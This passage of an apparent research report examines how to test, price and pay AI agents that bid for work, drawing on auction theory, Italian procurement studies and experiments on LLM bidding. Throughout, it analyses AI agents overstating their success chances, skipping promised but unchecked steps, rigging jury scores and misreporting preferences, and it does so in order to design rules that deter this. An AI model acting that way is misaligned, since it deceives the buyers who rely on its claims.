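Ten test migrations cost far more than one $70 job justifies, so small buyers need to share results. A third party can test the agent once and issue an attestation, a signed statement of how the agent performed. Buyers then have to trust the third party, which may be paid by the operators whose agents it tests.

Mittal proposes that the certifier publish a record that others can reproduce, including the benchmark, the random seed and the full transcript. The certifier's role would then be closer to vouching for the record than to passing judgment. These records would go into a public log that allows additions but no deletions. Mittal takes the idea for the log from Certificate Transparency, which made wrongly issued website certificates easier to catch by logging certificates publicly.

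Buyers should use attestations to save money, not as the basis of trust. If a certifier turns out to be corrupt, buyers can go back to running their own tests. A certifier can also post a deposit that it forfeits if a repeat test exposes an inflated result, and buyers can compare its predictions with the results of their own jobs.

Comparing predictions with outcomes exposes large lies quickly. If a certifier vouches for a 90% success rate and the true rate is 55%, ten jobs will usually reveal the difference. If the true rate is 85%, a buyer needs about 250 jobs to have a good chance of noticing. A certifier that exaggerates slightly for every client could therefore stay in business for a long time.

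Mittal concedes that collusion between an operator and a certifier is profitable in the short run, before buyers have seen enough results. The log exposes invented results but not a biased choice of tests. Repeating tests also costs money, and nobody has tried the design in a live market.

Making a test reproducible conflicts with keeping it hidden, because anyone who can reproduce a test can practise for it. As a compromise, the certifier could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the tasks before the test, and the tasks themselves once it stops using them. Outsiders could then check old results without seeing current tasks.

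Choosing the test matters as much as running it honestly. *Skillsets on the Chain* (2026) proposes that a verifying agent run each applicant in an isolated environment, but for AI models it uses a test set declared by the applicant, so an operator could declare an easy one. *TessIndex* (2026) proposes running an example task inside secure hardware that can prove what software ran. This makes it harder to swap the agent during the test, but a cheap agent would still pass a single task 55% of the time.

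*Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that certification should cover a particular kind of task and become stricter when actions are irreversible or could harm others. A certificate for comparing database products shouldn't count towards permission to change a live database.

*Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), a study of add-on skills for agents, suggests that assessors should write their own profile of what a skill can do and attach it to the exact version they inspected. It also warns that one trial run can miss faults because it exercises only some of the code. An agent that handles 5,000 tidy records correctly may still fail when there are duplicates.

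### Work with no known answer

The shop can't score an agent on a new privacy policy by counting, as it can with records. *DelegateEval* (2026) describes contract-first decomposition, in which the buyer keeps splitting a task until there is a way to verify each part. The shop could check separately whether the policy names every company that receives customer data, gives the correct contact address and states how long the shop keeps records. These checks wouldn't show whether the policy makes sense as a whole.

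When the task is to review documents, the buyer can plant errors so that the correct answer is known in advance. For example, a buyer could swap the two parties in one clause of a contract and see whether the agent notices. This tests only for that kind of mistake, and real contracts may contain others.

When a task's result depends on taste or on events years away, a test before the award can't replace a person's judgement of samples of the agent's earlier work.

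### Registries in use

Attestations and expiry dates are useful only if they stay attached to the right agent, which requires more than a name. According to *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), an agent's identity should connect its operator, address, model or software version, permitted tasks and past behaviour.

The Ethereum standard ERC-8004 is the largest public attempt so far. Its identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing the agent. A second registry collects customers' feedback, and a third is meant for independent checks of an agent's work. To make these checks, validators could repeat the work, supply a cryptographic proof or rely on secure hardware.

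The third registry, which matters most for testing, doesn't seem to be in real use yet. In April 2026, Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* listed it as running only on test networks. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed launch on the three main networks it studied up to 13 May. Lehmann's *AI Agents in the Ethereum Ecosystem (ERC-8004)* (2026) still describes validation as "in development".

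Registration is much more common. Lehmann has counted more than 1.17 million registrations so far, but only 87,754 of them, or about 7%, link to a working file. Xiong and colleagues examined 173,473 registrations and found that 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file and at least one declared service. They counted declared services, so these figures don't show how many agents would answer a request.

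OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, which covers only Ethereum up to 9 June, found that about 95% of 34,019 agents had no recorded clients. This may understate real activity because most agent work takes place outside the blockchain, but a buyer who looks up an agent on the blockchain will usually find nothing useful.

The registry also does little to stop operators from retrying under new names. On Ethereum, batch transactions created 48% of all registrations, and the largest batch created 182. A platform that charges for each test attempt shouldn't rely on the registry to limit how many names an operator can register.

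If the validation registry comes into use, buyers will have to judge the validators. Quicknode (2026) describes two warning signs: a validator that scores every agent between 95 and 100, and a "safety" score that comes from a test of something else, such as cost. A score with no link to a published test definition deserves less weight.

Other projects connect agents to website domains, which people already have to register. Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* combines domains, certificates and a public log, but its specifications are still drafts. In September 2026, Domain Brief's *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben*, a German trade newsletter article, reported that there were about half a dozen competing proposals and that the IETF, which sets internet standards, had no working group yet. One of the proposals, DNSid,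 would keep an accountable party attached to an agent even after its domain changes hands. A lasting identity would make a failed test harder to escape, though none of these identities shows that an agent is any good.

### Questioning low bids in Turin

Even an able agent may submit a price it doesn't intend to keep. The best evidence on checking bids comes from roadworks in northern Italy. In *Awarding Price, Contract Performance and Bids Screening*, Decarolis (2013) studied what happened when two public authorities in Turin began giving contracts to the lowest bidder.

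Until 2003, Italian authorities had to award most public works contracts below about €5 million under a rule that automatically excluded the lowest bids. In January 2003, after a collusion case became public, the city of Turin replaced this rule with first-price auctions, in which the lowest bid wins unless the authority's engineers judge it unreliable. The county did the same two months later. The central government challenged the switch in court, which kept other authorities from copying it until 2006.

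Decarolis used similar authorities that kept the old rule as a comparison group, subtracting the change in their results from the change in Turin's over the same period. The study covered simple works, mostly roads, with a maximum price between €300,000 and €5 million. Firms bid by offering a discount from that maximum.

| Change after the switch | City of Turin | County of Turin |
|---|---|---|
| Winning discount, as a share of the maximum price | up about 13% | up about 8% |
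| Cost overrun, as a share of the maximum price | up about 6% | about a third of the city's increase, not statistically significant |
| Delay, as a share of the contract's length | up about 28% | about a third of the city's increase, not statistically significant |
| Days from opening the bids to the award | up 24 to 34 | up 35 to 59 |

On a €1 million contract, the city would save €130,000 at the award, then lose €60,000 of that to overruns. The loss is "at least half" of the savings in the paper's abstract, but between a third and a half in its main text.

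The time the county took to choose a winner after opening the bids grew by almost twice as much, which Decarolis takes as a sign of closer checking. During this period, engineers could ask bidders to justify their prices. Decarolis concludes in the abstract that screening prevents the worse performance, but reduces the initial savings by a third and delays the award. The savings fall partly because firms that expect hard questions offer smaller discounts, which weakens competition.

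On the same €1 million contract, the county would save €80,000 at the award and lose perhaps €20,000 to overruns, or nothing if that small estimate is noise. Its final saving would be about €60,000 to €80,000, close to the city's €70,000. Screening seems to have made little difference to the final cost, and its main benefit may have been shorter delays on the roads.

The evidence for screening is weaker than the evidence that the switch lowered prices. It comes from two authorities that also differed in other ways. The county depended more on state money, so it had less room to pay for overruns, and road maintenance was one of its few main tasks. When Decarolis allowed for separate trends in each authority, the effect on discounts remained, but the effects on overruns and delays were no longer statistically significant.

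The number of days is also a rough measure of checking. After the switch, the city still took longer than the county, an average of 121 days against 102. The estimated increases are relative to other authorities, where awards had become faster.

Screening didn't cost much by construction standards. Two engineers at €165 a day each for 58 days cost about €19,000, or roughly 2% of a €1 million contract. The same share of the shop's $70 job is $1.40, which would pay only for an automated check.

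Small Italian authorities had a similar problem. When a later reform forced more of them to use first-price auctions, some complained that they couldn't afford the engineers. Decarolis recommends a central office that screens bids for many authorities. In an agent market, the platform could do this job.

### How to ask about a low bid

Under Article 69 of the EU's 2014 public procurement directive, a public buyer must ask the bidder for an explanation when a price appears abnormally low. The bidder might point to a cheaper method or unusually good terms from a supplier. The buyer may reject the bid only if the evidence doesn't account for the price, and must reject it if the price is low because the bidder breaks environmental, social or labour law. The directive sets no percentage below which a bid counts as abnormal.

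The rule gives an efficient bidder a chance to keep its low price, but it takes time. Under the Italian procedure that Decarolis describes, from 2006 a bidder had at least 15 days to justify its price in writing, then at least 5 more to answer the engineers' remarks, and then at least 3 days' notice of a meeting.

An agent can answer within seconds, which removes most of the delay, but a language model can easily write a convincing explanation for any price. The shop should therefore ask the $40 bidder for figures it can check, such as its expected token use, its final bills for similar jobs and the cost of each promised step. If the tokens alone would cost $55 at the model's public price, the bidder has to explain who will pay the other $15. It may have a good explanation, such as unused credit with the model company. If the agent can meet the price only by skipping the backup, the shop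 should reject the bid, much as a European authority must reject one that depends on breaking labour law.

### Why automatic rejection turned awards into lotteries

Buyers can also use a formula to reject suspicious bids, which may seem easier than testing. In Italy, unreliable contractors kept winning with very low prices. The country first demanded larger deposits from them, and in 1998 it settled on such a formula, the average-bid auction.

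The Italian formula left out the highest and lowest 10% of discounts and averaged the rest. It then averaged the remaining discounts above that average. The firm with the largest discount below this second average won, so the lowest price always lost. Florida's transport department used a simpler version, in which the bid closest to the average won.

*Comparing Public Procurement Auctions* (Decarolis, 2018) shows why these rules fail. Suppose ten agents compete under the Florida rule for a job with a maximum price of $100, and nine of them bid $100. The tenth could do the job for $60 and bids $90. The average bid is $99, so the tenth agent loses because its lower price is $9 from the average, while the other bids are $1 away. It does best to bid $100 too and take a one-in-ten chance in the tie-breaking draw.

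The same logic holds for any number of bidders above two. The buyer pays a high price, and the winner is random. This reduces the risk of default, because the winner is paid well and reckless firms are no more likely to win than others. But it removes most of the reason to hold an auction. Decarolis estimates that average-bid auctions for Italian roadworks would fail to pick the lowest bidder two-thirds of the time and raise the average cost of doing the work by a sixth.

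A lottery also attracts bidders who enter only for the chance of being picked. In the city of Turin, the average number of bidders per contract fell from about 60 under the old rule to about 8 after the switch.

Submitting several bids as a group works even better, because the group can move the average. Suppose six independent agents bid $100 each, and a group of four submits three bids of $94 and one of $98. The average is $98, so the group is certain to win, at almost the maximum price. In the Turin case, prosecutors accused about 95 firms of forming eight cartels to manipulate these auctions.

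Those firms had to find partners and trust them. In an open agent market, one operator could submit all four bids by listing four agents. A platform can still use the average to decide which bidders to question, but it shouldn't use it to choose the winner.

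## Scoring bids and paying on results

A buyer that cares about quality as well as price can hold a scoring auction. It announces in advance how it will score price and quality, and the highest-scoring bid wins. Fradkin and Krishnan expect a mature market for AI agents to work roughly like this and cite a 1993 paper by the economist Yeon-Koo Che for the idea.

### Putting a price on quality

Suppose the shop would pay $10 for each day that its records arrive before Friday. It announces that it will subtract $10 a day from each bid before comparing prices. One operator's costs depend on how quickly its agent works:

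| Delivery | Operator's cost | Cost after a $10-a-day credit | Cost after a $20-a-day credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday | $70 | $70 | $70 |
| Thursday | $75 | $65 | $55 |
| Wednesday | $90 | $70 | $50 |

The operator does best to promise Thursday, because the extra day costs it $5 and earns a $10 credit. It would make the same promise against any other bidders, since competition affects only how much it can charge above its costs. If the shop offered $20 a day to hurry bidders up, the operator would promise Wednesday, and the shop would be paying for a day that costs the operator $15 to provide and is worth only $10 to the shop. The simplest safe choice is to set each credit at what the quality is worth to the buyer.

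If the agent promises Thursday and delivers on Friday, the shop will notice and can take back the $10. It can't do the same for a backup it can't check. Suppose a backup costs the operator $8 and earns a $15 credit. Every bidder will promise one, so the credits cancel out, and bidders that plan to skip the backup have the advantage because they can bid $8 less. A promise should therefore count towards the score only if the buyer can check it later.

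### Claimed success probabilities in a score

A single job can't show whether a stated success probability is accurate, so the cheap agent in the flat-fee example could win by claiming 90% instead of its true 55%. Paying only on success doesn't solve this on its own. *Fault tolerant mechanism design* (Porter, Ronen and colleagues, 2008) gives a simple example in which attempts cost nothing. The agent that claims the highest success probability gets the job, and the buyer pays it a fixed amount if it succeeds. Every agent then claims to be certain of success, because it loses nothing by failing.

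The experimental market that Fradkin and Krishnan built for their six models adds a penalty for failure. Each model states a success probability, p, and an ask, which is the payment it wants if it succeeds. The bid's score is

p × (utility − ask) − (1 − p) × penalty − expected running cost.

Utility is the value of a finished task, which they set at 90 credits for every task. The platform pays the running costs and gives the task to the available model with the highest positive score. The penalty rises with the stated probability:

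penalty = ρ × utility × (0.5 + p),

where ρ is a constant. A model that fails after claiming 100% therefore pays three times as much as one that fails after claiming 0%.

The $100 job shows what this corrects. Suppose ρ is 0.2, so an operator pays $28 for a failure after a claim of 90% and $21 after a claim of 55%. The careful agent claims 90%, asks for $25 and scores about 45. If the cheap agent truthfully claims 55%, it scores lower even if it asks for nothing. If it claims 90%, it can ask for $41 and still win. Its operator then collects $41 in 55% of cases and pays $28 in the rest, for an average profit of about $10. The larger penalty for claiming 90% reduces that profit by only about $3.

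A larger ρ would help. In this example, lying becomes unprofitable once a failure after a 90% claim costs the agent more than about $51. But even then, honesty isn't generally the most profitable strategy, because nothing makes the incentives to understate and overstate balance at the true figure. An agent that is sure to win the job does better by understating its chances of success, since a lower claim reduces the penalty. An agent that would narrowly lose the job may do better by overstating them.

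The penalty also can't correct honest overconfidence like Gemini's. Fradkin and Krishnan present the score as a rule of thumb for routing work inside one system, not as a way to get outside agents to bid truthfully.

### Why rewarding accurate forecasts isn't enough

Switching to the Brier score as the penalty would not guarantee honest forecasts. It rewards honesty only when nothing else depends on the forecast, and here the forecast also decides who wins.

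Suppose the shop pays a flat fee, ranks bids by claimed value minus price, and deducts $250 times the squared error of the winner's forecast. If the cheap agent claims 75% instead of 55%, the deduction grows by an average of $250 × 0.2², or $10. But its claimed value rises by $20, so it can charge $20 more, keep the same rank, and earn $10 more on average.

More generally, exaggerating by e costs the agent $250 × e² and lets it charge $100 × e more. When e is small, e² is much smaller, so a little exaggeration always pays. The most profitable exaggeration is 20 percentage points with a $250 deduction and 10 points with a $500 one. Raising the deduction reduces the exaggeration but never removes it. It also makes honest failures expensive, since an agent that truthfully states 90% and then fails loses $405 with the $500 deduction.

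### Making the winner bear the result

Porter and colleagues solve the problem by keeping the winner's own claim out of its payment. Each agent states its success probability and its cost. The surplus it offers is

stated probability × value of success − stated cost.

The agent that offers the largest surplus wins. If it succeeds, the buyer pays it the value of the finished job minus the next-best surplus. If it fails, the value is zero, so the agent pays the buyer the next-best surplus.

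For the $100 job, the careful agent offers $90 − $20 = $70 and the cheap agent offers $55 − $5 = $50. The table shows what happens if both tell the truth and if the cheap agent claims 90% to win.

| | Careful agent wins honestly | Cheap agent wins by lying |
|---|---|---|
| Next-best surplus | $50 | $70 |
| If the job succeeds | Receives $50 | Receives $30 |
| If the job fails | Pays $50 | Pays $70 |
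| True success probability | 90% | 55% |
| Running cost | $20 | $5 |
| Average profit | $20 | −$20 |

The careful agent's average profit is 0.9 × $50 − 0.1 × $50 − $20 = $20, which equals its true surplus of $70 minus the next-best offer of $50. The lying agent has a true surplus of $50 and has to beat an offer of $70, so it loses $20 on average.

The winner's average profit equals its true surplus minus the next-best offer, so its own claim affects only whether it wins. An agent therefore profits from winning only when its true surplus is larger than every other offer, and telling the truth makes it win in exactly those cases. If a false claim changes the result, the agent either wins a job that loses money by overclaiming or misses a profitable one by underclaiming. This is true whatever the other bidders say, so an agent doesn't need to guess their bids or whether they are lying.

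The shop ends up with $50 either way. If the job succeeds, the shop gets $100 of value and pays the operator $50. If the job fails, the shop gets nothing from the work but collects $50 from the operator. In effect, the operator has bought the result for $50 and carries all the risk.

The shop gives up some money for this certainty, because the careful agent's operator keeps $20 of the $70 average surplus the agent produces. Closer competition reduces the operator's share. If another agent had truthfully offered a surplus of $68, the operator would have kept $2 and the shop $68.

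The payment also gives the operator a reason to keep using a good agent after winning the job. If the careful operator switched to the cheap setup, its average profit would fall from $20 to zero, whereas the same switch was profitable under the flat fee. Porter and colleagues point out that many of their results still hold when agents can fail on purpose to save money. But the payment protects only work that affects the result the buyer checks, so it does little to protect steps like the backup.

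### What the payment rule requires

The first requirement is a trustworthy verdict on whether the job succeeded. Either a neutral party has to decide, or both parties have to agree on an automatic test before the work starts. The shop can't be the judge, because if it called a successful job a failure, it would keep work worth $100 and collect $50 as well.

The operator must also be able to pay. If the shop can recover only $4 from the cheap operator, the same lie earns the operator almost $10 on average instead of costing it $20. A bond can deal with this.

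An agent may also overclaim because it misjudges its own ability. If the cheap agent wrongly believes that it succeeds 90% of the time, it wins the job and its operator loses $20 on average, just as if it had lied. The shop still receives the $70 that the careful agent offered, as long as the operator pays, but the careful agent loses work it would have done better. Repeated losses should eventually persuade the cheap agent's operator to measure the agent's success rate or leave the market.

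Finally, Porter and colleagues assume that operators care only about average profit. In the example, the careful operator accepts a 10% chance of losing $70, including its running cost, for an average profit of $20. An operator with thousands of small jobs can treat such losses as a normal expense, while someone with one agent and little savings might reasonably stay out. *Fault Tolerant Mechanism Design for General Task Allocation*, by Zhao, Ramchurn and Jennings, extends the approach to jobs that several agents do together and shows that it applies if and only if the agents are indifferent to risk in this sense.

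### Jobs that depend on each other

Splitting a job among several winners can make the rule expensive. Suppose the shop needs its records moved and its website changed to read the new database. The two parts are worth $100 together, but either one alone is worth nothing. Only one agent can do the first part, and only one other agent can do the second. Both are certain to succeed at no cost. If either agent were missing, the shop would get nothing, so under the rule the shop pays each of them the full $100, or $200 in total for work worth $100.

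Porter and colleagues prove that when the value of one task depends on another, no payment rule can always choose the best agents, make honesty their best strategy, cover their expected costs and also protect the buyer from an expected loss. The shop can avoid this problem by buying both jobs as a package from one operator, which can hire other agents. That operator then faces the same difficulty, but it may know more about the agents it hires.

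### Smaller fines when the buyer can see the costs

Fines of $50 or $70 on a $100 job would put off many honest operators. Porter and colleagues show how to reduce them if the buyer can verify what the work cost. The buyer reimburses that cost and, if the result beats the next-best offer, adds a small share of the difference. If the result falls short, the operator pays the same share of the shortfall.

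With a 5% share, the careful operator makes $1.50 after covering its $20 cost if the job succeeds and loses $3.50 if it fails. Its average profit is $1. A cheap agent that lies to win loses $1 on average. The shop keeps about $69 on average, compared with $50 under the original rule.

This could suit an agent that calls its model through the shop's own account. The guarantee is somewhat weaker, because telling the truth is an agent's best policy only if the other agents do so too. Smaller fines also weaken the incentive to be truthful. An operator loses only five cents for each dollar of the shop's money that its agent wastes, and an expected loss of $1 won't stop a newcomer from lying to get its first review.

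### Whether language models tell the truth when it pays

A payment rule can make honest bidding the best strategy without bidders realising it. People often misreport even when they have nothing to gain, so it isn't obvious what language models will do. No published experiment seems to have tested Porter's rule on language models, but several have tested simpler rules that also make honesty the best strategy.

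Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, studied rules for assigning people to places without payments, such as students to schools. Each agent submits a ranked list, which need not match its true preferences. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash played five applicants at a time, with full information about everyone's preferences.

When applicants chose in random order, so that lying could never help, the models were truthful 99% to 100% of the time, compared with 40% to 60% for people in earlier experiments. Deferred acceptance, a more complicated rule that many school systems use, also makes honesty the best strategy. Under that rule, the models were truthful 95% of the time on problems where people were truthful about 55% of the time.

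Under a rule once used in Boston schools, an applicant can gain by not naming a popular first choice. The models often misreported their preferences under this rule, and those that did frequently got a better place. The same models were honest under another rule, which is some of the clearest evidence that the award rule matters.

The theory didn't always predict behaviour, though. Under a rule called top trading cycles, telling the truth is again the best strategy, but Gemini was typically truthful only 70% to 90% of the time. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that the rule may be too complicated for the models to follow reliably. Truth-telling was also lower when the prompt described a job market instead of a school or nursery, although the problem was identical. The models sometimes named the rule or its best strategy without any hint in the prompt, presumably because it appeared in their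 training data. A platform that invents its own payment rule can't count on the models having been trained on it.

Auctions involve money and are closer to bidding for work. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, gave four older models a private value between $0 and $49 for an item. Three bidders competed under two versions of the second-price rule. They submitted sealed bids in one, while in the other the price rose in steps and each bidder only had to decide whether to stay in. Bidding the true value is the best strategy in both.

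| Model | Average error, sealed bids | Average error, rising price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

The negative numbers mean the models bid too little. They most often planned to bid just below the item's value to keep a profit margin. That makes sense when winners pay their own bids, but here it only reduced their chance of winning.

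With sealed bids, telling the models that their bid determines whether they win but not what they pay reduced the average size of their errors from $3.20 to $1.95, and setting out the possible outcomes reduced it to $1.29. Both results narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for all 20 prompts tested. Asking the models to think about the other bidders made their bids worse.

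The models' written plans were a poor guide to whether a prompt had worked. Bids improved after the first explanation, but none of the 600 plans written after it repeated its point. Another prompt got many models to discuss the worst case but had no clear effect on their bids. A platform that wants to know whether agents understand its rules should look at their bids.

Newer models probably need less help. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-5-mini bid almost exactly as theory predicts when it knew what the item was worth to it. When the item had the same unknown value for everyone, all five models tested, including GPT-5-mini, suffered more from the winner's curse when winners paid their own bid than when they paid the second-highest bid. An agent may therefore understand the payment rule but still misjudge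 the job.

Models can bid very differently under the same rule. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports that the small model Llama 3.1 8B bid its exact true value in only one of 30 trials, while Llama 4 Scout did so in all 30. The outcome was still efficient every time with both models, because the smaller one usually bid close enough to its true value. In an early run, Llama 4 Scout's bids also seemed untruthful, but the researchers' software had read the first number in each response instead of the last. A platform that fines agents for their bids would need to rule out such errors first.

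The success of rising prices suggests another way to run Porter's rule. The platform could promise the winner $100 if the job succeeds, then have operators bid for the right to try, with the price rising a dollar at a time. The cheap agent should drop out at $50, leaving the careful agent to pay $50 and collect $100 if it succeeds, the same result as before. No agent would have to state a probability, so none could exaggerate one, but each would still have to know its own chances to decide when to drop out.

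### Judging a plan instead of a probability

A bidder could also explain how it would do the job and let others judge the explanation. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (Alazraki, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four Qwen3 models of different sizes on search and coding tasks. The choice of model mattered most on hard tasks. The smallest model succeeded about 90% as often as the largest on the easiest tasks, but only about 21% as often on the hardest.

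Each agent submits a short plan as its bid. The system then estimates two quantities:

- cost = weight × the model's price per token × the length of the plan
- value = weight × the plan's entropy + a weighted sum of marks from a jury.

Entropy here measures how unpredictable the wording is, which the researchers treat as a rough sign of useful content. Every agent, including the plan's author, sits on the jury and scores the plan from 0 to 5. The researchers set the weights using separate training tasks. The plan with the lowest cost minus value wins provisionally. Agents cheaper than the winner can then study winning and losing plans from similar tasks and submit a revised plan. The best revision wins if it beats the provisional winner.

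| | Success, largest model alone | Success, strategy auction | Change in cost per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 63.8% | 67.3% | −42% |
| Coding | 58.4% | 61.1% | −25% |

The auction used less than 1% of the computing cost. It also did better overall than three systems that chose a model by reading only the task description. This seems to be partly because a plan can reveal overconfidence before the work starts. The largest model sometimes planned to answer from memory instead of searching, or left out basic checks, while smaller models relied more on their tools.

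But these agents weren't competing for money. Fradkin and Krishnan don't count the system as a true market, because the agents never put a price on their own expected success and cost. In an open agent market, operators would have reasons to manipulate every part of the score. A short plan lowers the estimated cost even if the agent later uses millions of tokens. An agent on the jury can give itself a 5 and its competitors a 0. An operator can have an expensive model write the plan and a cheap one do the work. Operators could also learn what impresses the jury from the archive of winning plans, which helped the small models improve.

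A platform could use an outside jury and replace the plan's length with a firm price. It could also make the plan binding. If the winning agent proposed to rehearse the move on a copy of the database and compare the record counts, the shop could write both steps into the contract and require the rehearsal copy and the counts before paying. The jury should give no credit for steps that leave nothing to check, since any agent can promise those.

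## Using records of past work

An operator that hopes for more work has a reason to do well beyond what any single contract provides, because a disappointed buyer can go elsewhere next time and warn others. Whether this keeps the operator honest depends on how much the future work is worth.

### When a good name is worth keeping

The careful agent from the $100 job costs $20 to run and earns a flat fee of $25, so its operator makes $5 a job. If the operator secretly switches to the cheap model for one job, it saves $15, and the chance of failure rises by 35 percentage points, from 10% to 45%. Suppose a failure ends its business with the buyer. The switch then costs the operator more than it saves only if

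0.35 × profit from future business > $15.

The future business therefore has to be worth more than about $43, or nine jobs at $5 each.

Even an honest operator can't count on nine more jobs, because the careful agent still fails one time in ten. If the buyer always has more work, the agent will do ten more jobs on average before a failure ends the relationship, for a total profit of $50, which is barely enough to make switching unprofitable. If there is also a 2% chance after each job that the buyer has no more work, the future business is worth less than $42, and switching is more profitable.

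Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when sellers keep their promises if they care only about money and no court enforces those promises. A seller does so only if the future profits it would lose are worth more than the one-time gain from breaking its promise. Their main result is that good communication between buyers isn't enough to prevent cheating. A seller whose price only just covers its costs has no profit to lose, so it cheats even if every buyer hears about every bad sale. To get good work, buyers have to pay more than it costs to produce.

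This conflicts with taking the lowest bid. A buyer that bargains the careful agent down from $25 to $20 saves $5 but leaves the operator with no profit to lose if the relationship ends. The table shows the lowest fee at which honesty is more profitable than overclaiming, assuming one failure still ends the relationship.

| Chance that the buyer has another job | Fee needed | Buyer's average gain |
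|---|---|---|
| 95% | $26.50 | $63.50 |
| 90% | $29 | $61 |
| 75% | $39 | $51 |
| 50% | $67 | $23 |

The buyer could instead hire the cheap agent openly for $5 and gain $50 on average. Paying extra for honesty is barely worthwhile when the chance of another job is 75%, and not worthwhile when it is 50%.

Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, gives a formula for the extra payment:

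price = cost + r × (cost − cost of the worst product on sale),

where r is the interest rate between one sale and the next. With r at 1%, the careful agent would need only 15 cents above its cost. The figure is so low because buyers in Shapiro's basic model learn the true quality after every sale, whereas a buyer here sees only whether the job succeeded. If buyers discover the true quality only one time in five, the extra payment is five times as large. If they discover it ten sales late, it is about ten times as large. Infrequent sales also raise it, because r then covers a longer period.

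Reputation should therefore work best for small jobs that buyers order often and can check quickly. It should work less well for the shop's database move, since the shop may not need another for years. But if a platform shares records between buyers, many one-time customers can together have roughly the same effect as one regular customer.

A platform also sees enough jobs to tolerate an occasional failure. If it drops any agent that succeeds on fewer than 16 of 20 jobs, it removes 98% of cheap agents and 4% of careful ones. An operator that uses the cheap model for all 20 jobs saves $300, so it needs about $320 of future profit at stake to stay honest. That is the profit from 64 jobs, far more than nine, but a careful agent can expect about 460 jobs under this rule before bad luck removes it, if the platform has that much work.

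### Rating contractors at an Italian utility

Acea, an electricity and water utility in the Rome area, hires contractors to maintain its electricity grid. It used to award these contracts on price alone. After some deadly accidents, it changed how its engineers inspected the work. *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues, 2023) tracks the results over ten years, using 8,974 inspections of 73 contractors.

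From October 2007, inspectors worked through a fixed list of 136 items, including materials, machinery, site safety and workers' legal status. They marked each item as pass, fail or impossible to inspect, and a typical visit covered 34 of them. Each item had a weight from 2 to 10. A contractor's "reputation index" was the weighted share of items it had passed in the previous 12 months.

At first Acea didn't tell contractors what the new inspections were for. On 20 December 2007 it announced that it would use the index to award contracts, with the score

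0.75 × discount + 0.25 × reputation index,

where the discount is the percentage a bidder takes off the maximum price. Three points on the index were therefore worth one point of discount. A contractor that raised its index from 25% to 90% gained as much as it would from an extra discount of almost 22 points, which was about the size of the whole average winning discount at the time.

Compliance rose from about 25% of inspected items before the announcement to more than 80% before the first scoring auction in 2010. It later settled at about 90%. These are some of the main categories:

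| Items | Before the announcement | Between announcement and first scoring auction | During scoring auctions | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order at the work site | 10% | 61% | 84% | 94% |
| Safety at the work site | 31% | 75% | 92% | 96% |
| Documentation | 33% | 65% | 84% | 93% |
| Carrying out the work | 19% | 84% | 97% | 98% |

Contractors made most of their improvement while price alone still decided who won. By 2010 the 12-month index no longer included their 2008 inspections, so they may have expected the switch to come sooner. The starting figure of 25% comes from only about two months of inspections, and no other utility kept comparable records, so the size of the improvement is less certain than its direction.

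Contractors seem to have responded to the reward, not just to the inspectors' presence. Before the announcement, they were less likely to pass items with larger weights, but afterwards they were more likely to pass them, by about 1.3 percentage points for each point of weight. They also did better on items they could fix within a month.

The same response could make a rating misleading if contractors neglect whatever it doesn't measure. Andreyanov and colleagues checked this by looking at power cuts, which weren't part of the index. Compared with customers of other utilities, Acea's customers had about 43 fewer minutes of long blackouts a year. Leaks from Acea's water pipes, which the new inspections didn't cover, showed no such improvement. Other changes in Acea's electricity business could explain part of the difference, but contractors don't appear to have improved their scores by neglecting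 the grid's reliability.

### What the ratings cost and why Acea dropped them

The better work cost Acea little or nothing extra. Winning discounts first rose by 6 to 7 percentage points relative to those at other utilities, probably because contractors had to win work before they could earn a record. Discounts then fell back to roughly their earlier level, but were 3 to 5 points above it while the scoring auctions ran.

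Several things changed at once in that last period, so Andreyanov and colleagues also modeled 34 scoring auctions. They estimated an average winning discount of 26.8% with the score and 27.0% on price alone, a difference that could easily be chance. With the score, winners' costs were slightly higher, but their profits were about 12% lower because low-cost and high-quality contractors competed more closely. The model treats money already spent on better work as a sunk cost, so contractors apparently bore it themselves.

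Acea was the largest buyer in its market, so contractors had a lot of future business to lose even at small profits. It also inspected often, with about 14 visits per contract in the data. These advantages may explain how Acea got better work without paying more for it, which seems to contradict Klein and Leffler. A small buyer on an agent platform has neither advantage unless the platform pools records and inspections.

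Andreyanov and colleagues value the safety improvement at €3.5 million to €5.3 million a year. They estimate that contractors committed about 163,000 fewer small safety lapses each year, and apply an industry rule of thumb of one fatal accident for every 200,000 to 300,000 lapses. That gives 0.54 to 0.82 fewer fatal accidents a year, which they multiply by four workers per accident and €1.62 million per life.

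The estimate is probably much too high. It implies that the ratings saved two or three lives a year, but a search of local newspapers found four deaths on Acea's jobs in 15 years. At the same value per life, preventing all four would have been worth about €0.4 million a year. The newspapers may have missed some deaths, though hardly enough to explain the difference. The estimated benefit from shorter blackouts, €6.6 million a year, is based on more reliable data.

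Acea stopped using the score in 2011, after about a year. Contractors had complained, and people within Acea disagreed about whether the score was legal, because Italian and EU rules called for scores to reflect the bid and not the bidder. Acea went back to price-only auctions but kept the inspections, and let inspectors suspend work when they found major problems. Compliance stayed at about 90%, so the score may not have been necessary once contractors had changed how they worked. Acea's contracts had always included penalties for bad work, but it never enforced them because the Italian courts were too slow.

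### How a rating formula works

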